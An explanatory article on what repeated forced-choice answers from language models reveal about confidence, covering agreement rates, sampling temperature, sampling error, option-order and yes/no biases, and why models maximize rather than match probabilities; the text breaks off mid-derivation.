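# What a language model's majority answer shows about its confidence: agreement, calibration and commitment in forced-choice questions

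## What a forced-choice result records

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People who study or deploy these models often ask them forced-choice questions, which allow only a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no, with no option to abstain or hedge. A model can answer the same question differently at different times, so testers tend to repeat the question and report the most common answer and how often the model gave it.

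Suppose a tester asks a model the same yes/no question 20 times. The model answers yes 18 times and no twice, and the tester writes down "yes, 90%". This figure records how often the model answered yes. Most readers will take it as some sort of confidence, and it may be, but any conclusion about whether yes is correct, or about what the model believes, requires further evidence.

A run is one answer to the prompt, generated independently of the others. The majority answer is the answer given in the most runs, here yes. The agreement rate is the share of runs that gave the majority answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes it as $C = n_{\text{maj}}/K$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of runs with the majority answer and $K$ is the total number of runs. Here $C = 18/20 = 0.9$. With only two options, $C$ cannot fall below 0.5, so a reported 55% is close to an even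 split.

Counting the answers takes some interpretation, because models return text that has to be classified as yes or no, usually by a script. Some replies fit neither. Ding counts replies that the script cannot parse as incorrect, while *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) treats them as a separate category in the vote. In a batch of 20, each misread reply can shift the result by five percentage points.

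### How one answer arises

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, go through the process step by step. The network takes in the prompt as a sequence of tokens, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a long stack of processing blocks. At the end it puts out one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is likelier to come next. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

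$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_k$ is the token probability, the probability that the model assigns to $k$ as the next token. The exponential makes every term positive and preserves the order of the logits, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The remaining symbol, $T$, is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw. If the logit of "Yes" exceeds the logit of "No" by 2.2 and we ignore all other tokens, the formula reduces to $p_{\text{Yes}} = 1/(1 + e^{-2.2/T})$. This gives 90% at a temperature of 1, 99% at 0.5 and 75% at 2. The network and the prompt are the same in all three cases, so a result of "yes, 90%" is incomplete without the temperature.

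The program then draws one token at random, weighted by the token probabilities. It often excludes the less likely tokens first. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds some threshold. If "Yes" has a probability of 90% and the threshold is 80%, only "Yes" remains, and the tester will record 20 yeses out of 20. The program then appends the drawn token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

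When the answer is a single token that comes straight after the prompt, the share of yeses over very many runs approaches the token probability of "Yes", as Keeling and Street point out. Many current models do something more roundabout. They write a stretch of reasoning text first, and the answer depends on what that text contains. The chance of a yes is then an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might have written:

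$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\, P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning favours "Yes" in nine runs out of ten, and its answer nearly always matches its reasoning. When the model answers, the token probability of "Yes" is then close to 1 in most runs and close to 0 in the rest. A tester who looked at one run might well find 99.9% and mistake it for the model's overall rate of answering "Yes", which is about 90%.

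Outside users often cannot inspect a model's token probabilities or control its temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide for developers, says that temperature, top-p and token probabilities are available only with reasoning switched off; requests that use them with any other reasoning setting fail. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say that temperature settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5 too. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, and its text is omitted by default. A tester working with such a model is therefore mostly counting finished answers, produced at a temperature the company chose and after reasoning the tester has probably not read.

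### Three quantities that people call confidence

The tally estimates the answer probability, which is the model's chance of giving a particular answer under one fixed prompt and fixed settings. The answer probability matches a token probability only in the simple case where the model answers without reasoning, and only if the tester adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes ("Yes", "yes", "Sure").

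Stated confidence is a separate measure. It is the probability or percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, shows the model a question and the model's earlier answer, forbids any reasoning, and asks for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). A model that said yes in 18 of 20 runs could well pick "Likely" (60 to 70%). The tester would then have two different numbers and no obvious reason to prefer either.

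Stated confidence is also unstable. It is sampled as text, like every other answer, and Keeling and Street note that a model may report different figures on different occasions. The figure also depends on how the question is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answers fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways; changing the prompt alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 80%.

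Papers use different formulas to calculate "confidence" from the tally. The clinical study computes it as one minus the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are), scaled by the number of possible answer categories. For 18 yeses and 2 noes, with "unreadable" as a third category and the usual logarithmic scaling, that gives about 0.70. The same 20 answers thus yield a confidence of 90% or 70%, depending on which paper the tester follows. The clinical study presents its score only as a measure of answer stability.

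### Four readings of "yes, 90%"

Someone who reads "yes, 90%" might understand it in any of these ways:

- Habit: under this prompt and these settings, the model answers yes about nine times in ten.
- Accuracy: the answer yes has a 90% chance of being correct.
- Credence: the model's credence in the proposition, that is, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9.
- Commitment: the model is firmly committed to yes, in the sense that it keeps to the answer, and acts on it, when challenged or given stakes.

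The accuracy reading is that nine in ten of the answers the model gives with this much agreement are right. The 90% has to describe a group of answers because a single proposition is either true or false. This reading is a claim about calibration, the match between confidence and how often answers are right.

The tally directly supports only the habit reading, and 20 runs support it only roughly. The other three readings can each be true or false independently of it. The following invented cases illustrate this, and all of them produce the same record of 18 yeses and 2 noes.

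A large majority for one answer can come from habit. For example, a tester might ask a model whether a fair coin tossed in a closed room landed heads, yes or no. If the model tends to choose whichever option the prompt lists first, it might say yes in 90% of thousands of runs, although the chance that yes is correct is 50%. The model's credence, if it has one, is presumably 50% too, and its usual answer would switch to no if the tester wrote "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Option order also affects the answers of real models. Ding put 48 four-option science questions to two OpenAI models in the original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 runs each. The majority answer kept the same content across the orders in only 35% of the questions for the smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, and 56% for gpt-4.1.

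To illustrate accuracy, suppose a hospital has kept a record of every past question on which the model split 18 to 2, and the majority answer was right 90% of the time. A new question then gets 18 yeses and 2 noes. Staff who know nothing else about the question can reasonably estimate a 90% chance that yes is correct. But this split was a fluke. The model's probability of answering yes is 75%, which produces 18 or more yeses in about 9% of batches of 20. Its credence is also 75%, and it abandons the answer at the first objection.

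In the credence case, the model really does have degrees of belief. Suppose its credence that a certain bridge opened before 1900 is 0.9, and it always chooses the likelier answer. It will then say yes in almost every run, perhaps 97% of them once random sampling is taken into account. If it says no twice in 20 runs, that is slightly more often than usual, and the 90% agreement rate matches its credence only by luck. Its credences about bridges also happen to be too high, since only 60% of such answers are correct. Nor is it committed to its answer, since one mild challenge lowers its credence to a half.

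A clerical error is the easiest way to get commitment without agreement or calibration. The model wrote yes in all 20 runs, but in two of them it wrote "No doubt about it, yes", and the script recorded a no. The model would answer yes in nearly every further run, and its credence is above 0.99. It keeps its answer when challenged repeatedly and acts on it in tasks. However, the answer is a popular misconception.

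Ding found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in every combination of model, prompt style and test he examined, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. This makes agreement a useful clue to whether an answer is right, but the correlations are much too weak to justify reading the agreement rate as a probability of being right.

### Why people want more than the habit reading

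Measuring agreement takes less work than checking answers. A company that could trust high-agreement answers could accept them automatically and send only the others to a person or a more expensive model. Ding describes systems of this sort as common. They assume that high agreement means an answer is likely to be correct, which looks unsafe in his data. He analysed 265,000 runs, with 50 runs per question, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's runs agreed on a science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%), and an automatic acceptance rule would have accepted all of those errors. The 48% should not be applied to other settings, because the questions were very hard and gpt-4.1 is no longer a leading model.

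A model's habit of giving the same answer is enough for some uses, such as predicting its majority answer from fewer runs. Ding also simulated a procedure that stops asking once a consensus has formed, and it needed about 20 runs on average instead of 50, with no increase in majority errors.

In a panel of model judges, several models grade the same piece of work, and the operator trusts the grade they agree on. This is appealing if the judges make different mistakes. In a small exploratory check, Ding found 14 science questions that both gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected from each model's tendency to favour particular letters. Some of these questions may have been faulty. But if models from different companies share misconceptions, a second judge's agreement is weaker evidence of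 accuracy than it seems.

Researchers who want to know what a model "thinks" need the credence reading, which treats how often a model gives an answer as its confidence in that answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) takes consistency across sampled responses as the model's intrinsic confidence and tests whether the model's hedging words reflect it. In Keeling and Street's example, researchers infer a confidence of around 95% if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, and around 40% if it names him in 40 runs and two other directors in the other 60.

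Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say "the model is 95% confident", they generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for a fact about outputs. The propositions in question are about films and directors, not about which token follows which. Many of these researchers also say they want honest models, ones that report their own internal state accurately. That aim would be strange if they thought there was no such state. A model could produce well-calibrated percentages without reporting an internal state, by imitating a well-calibrated person.

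Keeling and Street allow that a model's answers over many runs might reveal a credence under the right settings, and they suggest a temperature of 1 without truncating the set of tokens sampled from. But they cannot find a mechanism that would make the credence show up reliably in the distribution of answers. The softmax explains why a model with a certain gap between two logits will say yes in about 18 runs out of 20, but it does not supply that mechanism, because the explanation would work equally well if the model had no beliefs.

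## What the agreement rate estimates and what changes it

The share of yeses in 20 runs is only a rough estimate of the probability that the model answers yes. That probability also changes with the temperature, the amount of reasoning and the wording of the prompt, and these changes can be larger than the sampling error.

### How much 20 runs can tell

Suppose each run is an independent draw that comes out yes with probability $p$, like a toss of a weighted coin. The tester sees the number of yeses and wants to know which values of $p$ fit it. A standard tool for this is the Wilson interval:

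$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of yeses, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 yeses in 20 runs, the interval goes from about 70% to 97%. The interval contains every value of $p$ for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count. For example, if $p$ were 70%, the tester would expect 14 yeses with a standard deviation of about 2, so 18 is just within the limit. A result of "yes, 90%" could therefore come from a model that answers no anywhere from about 3% to 30% of the time.

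Extra runs narrow the interval slowly. At the same 90% agreement rate, 50 runs give an interval of 79% to 96%, and 200 runs give 85% to 93%.

Even a unanimous batch leaves $p$ uncertain. If $p$ is 83%, the chance of 20 yeses in a row is $0.83^{20}$, or about 2.5%, so 83% is the lower end of the exact binomial two-sided 95% interval. A result of "yes, 100%" from 20 runs is therefore compatible with a model that answers no about once in six runs.

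In a small batch, the less likely answer can also win the vote. Suppose a model says yes with a probability of 60%. In five runs, no wins if it comes up three, four or five times, and the chance of that is

$$10 \cdot 0.4^3 \cdot 0.6^2 + 5 \cdot 0.4^4 \cdot 0.6 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.32.$$

Nearly a third of testers who used five runs would report "no" as the majority answer. The figure falls to about 17% with 21 runs and about 2% with 101.

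The agreement rate also tends to be too high when the runs are nearly evenly split, because the tester picks the winning answer after seeing the count. A model that gives each of two answers with 50% probability has an average agreement rate of 69% over five runs and 59% over 20.

All of these figures assume independent runs. If a provider stores its answer to a prompt and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated, 20 runs give no more information than one. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) used openly available models in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* partly to rule this out.

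Their paper also defines answer consistency by comparing the model to an oracle, an imaginary machine that guesses the right answer at a fixed rate. A model is consistent at level $c$ if it is equivalent to an oracle that is right with probability $c$. They set $c$ at 0.99 and calculate that this requires at least nine identical answers when a question with four or five options is repeated ten times. They call the model "SURE" on questions that meet this threshold.

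The definition is stricter than the test. An oracle with a rate of 0.99 produces nine or ten matching answers in almost every batch, but a model that gives its usual answer only 80% of the time still passes in 38% of batches. The Wilson interval for 9 out of 10 runs from 60% to 98%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer probability is near 99%. The test also checks only whether the answers match, whereas the oracle's answers are correct, so a model can be SURE and wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, was SURE and wrong on 18% of the questions in a general-knowledge test at a temperature of 0.3.

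### What temperature does to the tally

Take a model that answers with a single token and assigns 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "No" at a temperature of 1. Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising both probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them:

$$p_T = \frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.2 the power is 5, and the chance of yes rises to 88%. At a temperature of 0 the program always picks the more likely token, so the model answers yes every time. A tester who ran this model 20 times at 0.2 would typically get 17 or 18 yeses, and might well report "yes, 90%" for a model that was fairly close to an even split at a temperature of 1.

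Pinhanez and colleagues ran their ten repetitions at three temperatures. The small model Llama 3 8B was SURE on 53% of the general-knowledge questions at 0.3, on 25% at 0.7 and on 11% at 1.0. Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 98% to 94% over the same range, presumably because one option's logit was far above the others on most questions.

The same rate of agreement indicates a stronger preference at a higher temperature. In a two-option question, a 90% chance of yes at a temperature of 0.3 corresponds to only 66% at a temperature of 1. The results for Llama 3 8B fit this. When it was SURE, it was right 81% of the time at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0, although its overall accuracy fell from 59% to 43%. At the higher temperature, only questions with a clear favourite answer still counted as SURE, and that answer was usually right.

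Some hosted models still accept a temperature setting. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, set the temperature to 0 for GPT-5.2, two DeepSeek models and a range of Qwen3 models, all through the companies' official interfaces.

A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Pinhanez and colleagues write that it makes the next token deterministic "at least theoretically". In practice, computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a logit. In double-precision arithmetic, for instance, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ give slightly different results. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on which other requests are in the same batch. The difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can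 change which one comes first. In a long reasoning text, one different token can change everything after it. A provider may also have replaced the model between two runs.

### Certainty within a run and agreement between runs

For a model that reasons first, let $p_r$ be the chance of a yes once it has written the reasoning text $r$. The answer probability is the average of these chances, and the variation in the answers splits into two parts:

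$$P(\text{yes})\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{yes})\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_r(1-p_r)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}(p_r)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains at the moment of answering, averaged over reasoning texts. The second is the variation from one text to another. In the earlier example, the model's reasoning favours yes nine times out of ten. If the final token matches the reasoning 99.9% of the time, the total is about 0.09 and the first term is about 0.001, so roughly 99% of the variation comes from the reasoning.

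The last draw adds so little because the text before the answer usually states a conclusion, and repeating it is by far the most likely continuation. Only further runs can show whether the model would reach the same conclusion again.

Temperature also works differently here, because it affects every token of the reasoning. Suppose a model is asked whether a bridge opened before 1900, and it can begin its reasoning in one of three ways. It has a 40% chance of starting from the engineer's dates, which lead it to answer no. It has a 30% chance of starting from the building materials and a 30% chance of starting from the history of the railway line, and both lead it to answer yes. At a temperature of 1, it answers yes in 60% of runs. At 0.2, it starts from the engineer's dates much more often, and the share of yes answers drops to 32%. At 0, it always starts from the engineer's dates and always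 answers no. The single-token model above also answered yes 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but lowering the temperature pushed that share to 100%. A tester who uses a temperature of 0 to find out what a reasoning model "really" answers may therefore get the answer it gives less often at a temperature of 1.

The amount of reasoning is also a setting, but the model may not follow it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) counted the reasoning tokens that models produced. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 96.5%. A tester who compared "no reasoning" with "low reasoning" on these models would therefore mostly be comparing answers produced without reasoning in both conditions.

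Another problem with reading token probabilities instead of counting answers is that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, according to earlier work summarised in *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026). The mismatch is larger in models that are worse at following instructions.

### Repeating a prompt and rewriting it

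Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers to that exact prompt vary, but not whether the answer would change if the prompt were altered without changing the question's meaning, such as by listing the options in another order.

Suppose a model says yes in 95% of runs when the prompt ends with "yes or no", and in 40% when it ends with "no or yes". To separate the effect of the question's content from the effect of the order, we can convert the percentages to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. This gives 2.94 for the first prompt and −0.41 for the second. If the content contributes an amount $c$ in both cases, and the order adds $o$ when yes comes first and subtracts it when yes comes second, then

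$$c + o = 2.94, \qquad c - o = -0.41,$$

so $c = 1.27$ and $o = 1.67$. Log-odds of 1.27 correspond to a probability of 78%. The order effect is larger than the content effect, which is why yes loses its majority in second place.

Averaging 95% and 40% directly gives 67.5%, which is how often the model would say yes if the tester chose the order at random for each run. The 78% estimates how often it would say yes if the order had no influence, assuming the two orders shift the log-odds equally far in opposite directions. If the tester had used only the first prompt, more runs would have narrowed the interval around 95%, but the tester could not have estimated either figure from them.

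An order effect of this size can be almost invisible on an easy question. If the content alone would give an answer a probability of 99%, the same $o$ of 1.67 moves that probability only between 95% and 99.8%. Huang fitted a very similar equation to yes/no answers about moral dilemmas and found the same pattern. The form of the question hardly mattered when a model clearly favoured one side, but the two forms gave very different answers when it was close to undecided. So a small order effect on a set of questions may only mean that the questions were one-sided for that model. In Huang's data, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas and its answers still barely changed between forms, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also looked stable, but it was near a tie on only three, and the fit suggested large biases that were mostly hidden by its strong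 preference for one side.

In Ding's option-shuffle experiment, reordering the options often changed the content of the majority answer. Accuracy also fell, from 50% in the original order to 29% in the shuffled orders for gpt-4.1-mini, and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. With only 48 questions, the 95% intervals for gpt-4.1-mini are wide (35% to 65% and 19% to 41%) and overlap. Both models chose the last option, D, only about 15% or 16% of the time regardless of its text, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

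With 50 runs for each order, a majority is fairly stable, but on questions where two options were nearly tied, it might have changed in a second batch with the same order. The experiment didn't include such a batch, so some of the instability may be ordinary sampling variation.

### Order effects in newer models

Li and colleagues tested more recent models on four-option general-knowledge questions. They placed the correct answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth, and compared each model's accuracy across the four versions. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With DeepSeek-V3.2's longer built-in reasoning switched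 on, accuracy was nearly the same in every position.

The English results look reassuring, but in Chinese GPT-5.2 had an accuracy gap of 20.8 points even when it reasoned step by step. Accuracy gaps can also greatly understate instability. If a new order turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed.

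*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts the changes directly by asking each question once with every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once in every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen content changes at least once. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across positions. The paper proves that a common measure of bias, the standard deviation of how often the model picks each position, equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew.

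Very different behaviour can therefore produce the same bias score. Suppose two models answer a set of yes/no questions in both orders, and each picks the first-listed option 60% of the time. One model changes its answer with the order on 20% of the questions, always in favour of the first position. The other changes its answer on 80% of them, favouring the first position on 50% of the questions and the second on 30%. Both models have the same bias score, but the second model's answers are far less dependable.

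Ok and colleagues measured flip rates in 41 versions of openly available models on 12 tests. They took the letter with the highest token probability each time, so the flips came from the order of the options, not random sampling. More accurate models flipped much less often (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, consistent with the log-odds example. The flip rate also depends on how many orders the tester tries. In the models they tested with all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 38% over the four rotations and 47% over all 24.

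Hosted models are harder to test because their answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Ok and colleagues gave three closed GPT models the same general-knowledge test in different orders, asking for one-letter replies, and repeated one of the orders. They could then compare two calls with the same prompt to two calls with different orders.

| Model | Answer changed when the same order was repeated | Answer changed when the order was different |
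|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer more often after a reordering than after a repeat of the same order by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. For the other two models, reordering had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation between runs. Without the repeated order, a tester would have attributed all of the changes to option order. The flip rate over the four rotations, 34% for gpt-6-luna, would have overstated the effect of order even more, because comparing four calls finds more changes than comparing two.

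A tester can also combine the orders instead of choosing one. One method multiplies each option's probabilities under an order and its reversal, then picks the option with the larger product. In the worked example, yes gets $0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.38$ and no gets $0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03$, so the method returns yes. In the open models, on tests with at least three options, it lowered the flip rate considerably and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Most of the newly stable wrong answers were ones the model had already favoured. An answer that stays the same when the options are reordered is therefore less likely to be an effect of the layout, but it may still be wrong.

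### Leanings towards yes or no

With yes/no questions, a model may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. The simplest check is to ask the opposite question. Suppose a model says yes in 90% of runs when we ask whether a bridge opened before 1900, and in 60% when we ask whether it opened in 1900 or later. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the two rates should add up to 100% if they are probabilities. They add up to 150%, and the excess reflects a bias towards yes.

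Models' bias towards yes or no has no general direction to correct for. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models leaned towards no, whether no meant agreement or disagreement. In English, turning a neutral question with options A and B into a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to no by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no, including current reasoning models.

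When a prompt lists "yes or no", a model may lean towards or away from yes because of the word itself, its position as the first option, or the affirmative verdict it gives on the question. Asking the opposite question is not enough to separate these causes. Huang separated them by asking models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, with yes listed first and with no listed first. On a scale where −1 means the model always says no to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when yes came first. Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of position and leaves −0.70 for the word itself. The other −0.21 comes from position. With the neutral labels A and B in place of yes and no, the model showed no clear preference for the affirmative or the negative verdict.

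GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. It scored −0.08 on the yes/no version, indistinguishable from zero, so a tester who only asked opposite questions would have passed it. With neutral labels, however, it had a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, regardless of the question or which label stood for that verdict. More reasoning reduced this preference to +0.22, while the yes/no score stayed about the same. Balancing the wording and the order is therefore a good precaution, but a model that scores near zero on a balanced test may still have a leaning.

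When a question is negated, a model can change its yes or no without changing its judgment. Asked "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", a model might reply "Yes" and go on to say that Finn did nothing wrong. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected replies to plain and negated questions from eight models in six languages. It interpreted each reply twice, once with a fixed rule for the opening word and once by having another model judge the full sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negated ones. The full sentences expressed nearly the same judgments as the models' unconstrained replies. A script that reads only the first word could therefore count a model as contradicting itself under negation when its judgment has not changed.

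In the same experiment, every model leaned towards answering "no" to plain questions in each language tested. On average, models said an act was wrong 22 percentage points less often when the question used the word "wrong" than when it used the opposite term.

### How to spend 20 runs

Paraphrases are the broadest check because they change the whole sentence. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested small open models on facts such as where a person died, with five phrasings of each statement. One of their confidence scores is the share of phrasings that lead to the chosen answer. Another is the sum of that answer's probabilities in those phrasings, divided by five. If four of the five phrasings lead to the chosen answer, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the first score is 0.80 and the second is 0.68.

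For most of the models, the second score matched accuracy better than a probability from a single phrasing did. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 11 percentage points to 3. Answers from these models were not sampled, so repeating one phrasing would have produced the same result each time and could not have measured the disagreement between phrasings.

A tester with 20 runs can divide them between repetitions and rewritten prompts. Suppose a model's answer probability averages 80% over many equivalent prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts. Twenty runs of one randomly chosen prompt estimate that average with a standard error of about 21 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of prompt. The standard error is about 13 points with five runs each of four prompts, and about 9 with one run each of 20 prompts. The last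 design estimates the average best, but it cannot distinguish prompts that reliably produce a different answer from prompts on which the model varies by chance. Five runs each of four prompts give a first indication of this difference, at least when the prompts differ as much as the two option orders in the worked example.

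## Why a forced choice hides the probability behind it

The agreement rate depends on an answerer's credence and on the rule it uses to turn that credence into a yes or a no. Suppose two answerers both have a credence of 60% that a bridge opened before 1900. One always picks the likelier option, so it says yes in all 20 runs. The other says yes with a probability of 60%, so it averages 12 yeses in 20 runs. The tester will record "yes, 100%" for the first and about "yes, 60%" for the second, although their credences are the same.

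### Matching and maximizing

Psychologists call it maximizing when someone picks the likelier option every time, and probability matching when someone picks each option as often as it is likely to be right. The terms come from experiments on repeated guessing. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes a study by Koehler and James (2009) in which participants knew that an urn held 30 green and 10 red marbles and had to guess colours. Most of them matched. Always guessing green is right 75% of the time, while guessing green three times in four is right only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time.

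*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a question about a hypothetical deck with seven cards marked 1 and three marked 2. Participants predict the top card ten times, with a reshuffle each time. Those who predict 1 every time count as maximizers, and those who predict 1 seven times and 2 three times count as matchers. Matchers score worse, but we could work out the make-up of the deck from their predictions. We couldn't do this with a maximizer, who would make the same ten predictions if six, seven or all ten cards were marked 1.

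According to *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015), people switch to always choosing the most probable option if they get large financial incentives, regular feedback or extensive training.

Many rules lie between matching and maximizing, and one equation covers a whole range of them:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the credence. An answerer with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ matches, and one with a very large $b$ nearly maximizes. With $a = 0$, a 90% rate of yes answers could therefore reflect a credence of 90% if $b$ is 1, or 61% if $b$ is 5. Changing $a$ shifts the credence at which yes and no are equally likely, and $a$ is negative for someone who says yes only when fairly sure.

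### Models that get the probability in the prompt

To find out which rule a model follows, a tester has to know the probability behind its answer. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) specified this probability in the prompt. He told models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 2/3, and a second letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%, balanced the letters and their order over 12 versions of each prompt, and began a new conversation for every choice.

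The prompt plainly asked the models to match the stated probabilities, but they maximized instead. When the two probabilities were unequal and reasoning was on, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B picked the likelier letter in every reply. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, where exact matching would have produced about 166. For most of these models, the agreement rate was therefore 100% whether the stated probability was 67% or 99%.

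The models could handle the numbers. When Foster gave them a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, the three commercial models picked the less likely letter in 168 to 179 of 960 replies. Without the tool, they seem unable to introduce chance into an answer that follows from their reasoning.

Foster also had the models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which an opponent can exploit anyone who doesn't choose at random. In every reasoning text he sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the right mixture of the two options and then gave reasons for picking one. In one of them, Gemma 4 wrote that it ought to be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". When the payoffs made the two options exactly symmetrical, Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in all 1,440 replies in one of the game's two roles.

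Models might treat their own uncertainty about a fact differently from a probability given in an instruction, because the given probability is not a credence. But their training gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in both cases.

### How training can turn a matcher into a maximizer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the texts that contain a certain question continue with "Yes" and the rest continue with "No". The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the model assigns $p$ to "Yes", the average penalty is

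$$L(p) = -f \ln p - (1-f)\ln(1-p),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = f$. With $f = 0.6$, the penalty is 0.67 at $p = 60\%$ and 1.85 at $p = 99\%$, because the texts that continue with "No" become very costly. Next-token training therefore rewards matching.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a related argument to explain why models tend to be calibrated after this stage. If multiplying all the model's probabilities above some threshold by a common factor would lower its penalty, the model has not yet reached a minimum, and further training should correct this. But the model is calibrated to the text it learns from, so if most of the texts repeat a misconception, the model learns to repeat it at the same rate.

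Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of yes/no questions apart, so it says yes to each with the same probability $p$. Yes is correct for a fraction $q$ of them, and a correct answer earns one point. The expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. When $q$ is above 50%, this rises with $p$, so the best policy is to say yes every time, even if yes is correct for only 51% of the questions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes trained models' tendency to settle on a few outputs to the expected-reward objective itself.

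Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the starting model says yes with probability $p_0$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, training maximizes

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

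$$(2q-1) - \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right] = 0,$$

and therefore

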